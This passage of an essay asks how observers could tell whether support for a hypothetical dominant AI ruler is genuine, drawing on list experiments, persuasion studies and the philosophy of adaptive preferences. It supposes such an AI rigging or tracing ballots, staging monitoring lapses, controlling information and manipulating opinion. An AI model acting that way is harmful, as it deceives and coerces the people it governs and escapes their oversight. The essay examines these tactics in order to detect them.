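| Secret ballot | Most people vote to keep it | It can miscount, or trace the ballots | Critics vote for it |
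| Right to leave | Few people go, though they could | It can control what people hear about life elsewhere | Critics don't apply, in case it notes who does |
| Protected dissent | Critics speak freely and win few followers | It can protect only harmless critics | Critics stay silent, so there seem to be none |
| Behaviour when monitoring lapses | People act much as before | It can stage the lapse | People assume something is still watching |

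A list experiment protects people only if whoever reads the answers knows little else about them. Suppose a list has three ordinary items plus the AI, and a woman says she supports two of the four. If the AI already knows from her messages and purchases that she supports exactly two of the ordinary items, it can infer from her answer that she does not support it.

Placebo lists have a different weakness. Russians had no reason to fear criticising Castro, but under a ruler that seems to notice everything, nervous people might praise whatever an interviewer mentions. Suppose deflation accounts for 5 points of every gap, and fear adds 15 points for the AI and 10 for a pop singer. The gaps are then 20 and 15, and a researcher who subtracts the second from the first will conclude that only 5 percent of people are pretending to support the AI, when the true figure is 15 percent.

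People would have some reason to think an AI could tell when they were hiding their views. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 volunteers in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot in four conversations. Before the third, they learned from the experimenter that it would start using measurements of their pulse and pupils. A racing heart doesn't reveal what somebody thinks of the government, but a frightened person may not want to rely on that. Reassurance may not help much, since a promise of encryption made no difference to what people in Kazakhstan would say.

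Actions such as the flight from East Germany are harder to fake than answers to questions, but they can be ambiguous. If the same AI governed everywhere, people would have nowhere else to go, so staying would not show that they accepted it. People who break rules when monitoring lapses do not necessarily oppose the AI either, just as a driver who speeds when the cameras fail may still be content with whoever installed them.

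The most convincing test would be a paper ballot that people count by hand in front of observers, with an alternative government ready to take over. Voters would trust it only if they expected the AI to accept defeat. An AI that people could vote out would hardly be dominant any more, so a dominant AI would have to give up its dominance to allow this test.

### How much a reassuring survey is worth

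Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that support for an AI is real and that it conceals widespread opposition. A list experiment then finds no hidden opposition. If support is real, the chance of this result is 0.9, because the method sometimes gives false alarms. If there is hidden opposition, call the chance that the experiment misses it q. The observer should now put the probability that support is real at

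0.9/(0.9 + q).

If people trust the survey's anonymity, q might be 0.1, and the probability rises from 50 to 90 percent. If they don't, most opponents will lie on the list as well, so q might be 0.7, and the probability rises only to 56 percent. An observer who thinks the two situations equally likely should use the average, 0.4, which gives 69 percent.

An observer might start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that people's compliance is real. If the AI writes up the survey and would announce the same result whatever people said, that announcement is certain whether or not the compliance is real, so the observer's estimate stays at 50 percent.

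These numbers are invented, but they show that distrust weakens reassuring evidence much more than evidence of hidden opposition. If people distrust the survey and it finds hidden opposition anyway, the probability that support is real falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25 percent. That is a change of 25 points, compared with 6 for the reassuring result. Repeating the survey would probably add little, because people who were afraid to answer honestly the first time would still be afraid.

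It would also be hard to find out whether people trusted the survey, because that would mean asking the same frightened people another sensitive question.

### If the AI has changed people's minds

All these tests depend on a difference between what people say and what they privately think. If an AI had talked people into supporting it, that difference would not exist.

AI systems are already very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human experts try to change people's views on British policies. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

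The AI seems to have won because it made so many factual claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If people can't tell which has happened to them, asking them won't establish whether the resulting support is real.

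When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

Persuasion is also much weaker when the AI has to be discreet. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence outside research settings of the powerful effects seen in experiments.

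Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. A dominant AI might be able to, perhaps by requiring a monthly conversation as governments now require schooling. Suppose each conversation moved opinion by 10 points and half of the accumulated effect faded every month, which is faster than the fading Hackenburg and colleagues found. Opinion would eventually swing between 10 and 20 points from where it began. Nobody has tested whether conversations add up like this over years, and people might get bored or resentful instead.

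People resist persuasion when they distrust the speaker. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) warned some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which made it 28 percent less effective at correcting their mistaken beliefs about economic policy. But Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, found that people argued back less, and were persuaded more, when they thought they were talking to an AI. They saw little point in trying to persuade it. If that is the reason, they might argue even less with an AI that governed them.

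In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), AI increased people's belief in conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the effect. This reversal and the tendency of persuasion to fade suggest a test. If the AI stopped promoting itself for a year and independent critics could reply to what it had said, support that depended on its persuasion should decline. But the AI would again have to allow the test.

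### The fox and the grapes

People can also come to want what they have without anyone persuading them. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) uses the story to criticise theories that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's preferences. On such theories the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Philosophers call preferences like his adaptive.

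People who saw no way to remove an AI might similarly decide that governing themselves had never been worth the trouble. They would then vote for the AI sincerely, even in a secret ballot. Some might have started out pretending. Elster also cites Pascal's argument that people end up with preferences they at first only faked. According to the preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes*, if preferences adapted without limit, people would be satisfied whatever anyone did to them. Their approval would then not show whether they were well governed.

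The philosopher Bernard Williams held that people's acceptance of a ruler's justification doesn't count if the ruler's coercive power produced it, according to *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022). Otherwise the ruler could justify his power by using it. Aytac objects that this principle excludes too much. It would exclude people who may accept a government because its power over others is part of their identity, even though it has not coerced them.

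Influence alone can't make support false. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that every system that structures how people interact affects what they come to want, as do parents and schools. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, offers a narrower standard. He thinks adaptive preferences are bad because they depend on covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. Someone who instead knowingly decides to make the best of limited options may be acting quite freely.

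If Colburn is right, one could tell people how they came to support the AI and see whether they still did. Someone other than the AI would have to work out the true explanation and deliver it. A better test, where possible, would be to let one province govern itself for ten years. If its people still preferred the AI, their preference would not depend on the lack of an alternative. Ten years would be better than one because Elster notes that people can also want things more when they can't have them, so early enthusiasm for self-government might not last.

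### Perhaps the AI governs well

People might support a dominant AI simply because it governs well. If crime fell, courts became fair and children stopped dying of diseases that human governments had failed to cure, it would be strange if people were not grateful. A patient's trust in a surgeon isn't false just because the surgeon's own successes produced it. Likewise, support that a ruler earns through good results differs from support it gets through indoctrination, even though both come from its use of power.

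No evidence could refute the assumption that contented subjects must be frightened or brainwashed. The assumption can also be dangerous. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes David Enoch's view that choices that are not fully autonomous lack the usual protection against interference. Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences*, warns that defining adaptive preferences as a lack of autonomy encourages outsiders to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. Deprived people may be choosing sensibly among the options they have.

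Critics of a dominant AI might argue that its supporters don't know what they really want, but the AI could use the same argument against its critics. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) asks whether the ability to "correct" people's stated preferences could become a way to remove inconvenient feedback.

One way to tell gratitude from fear is to watch how approval changes after the AI makes a mistake. Suppose an error doubles hospital waiting times in one province. If approval there falls from 90 percent to 70 and stays at 90 elsewhere, people are judging the AI by its results and feel safe enough to complain. If approval stays at 90 in the province too, people there may be afraid or may not know who was responsible, and some may be loyal enough to forgive the mistake. The test works only if people can find out about the mistake from someone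 other than the AI.

Even people who sincerely support handing power to an AI may regret it a decade later, if the AI or their own wishes have changed. An earlier vote could not show that they still agreed, so they would need to be able to vote again.
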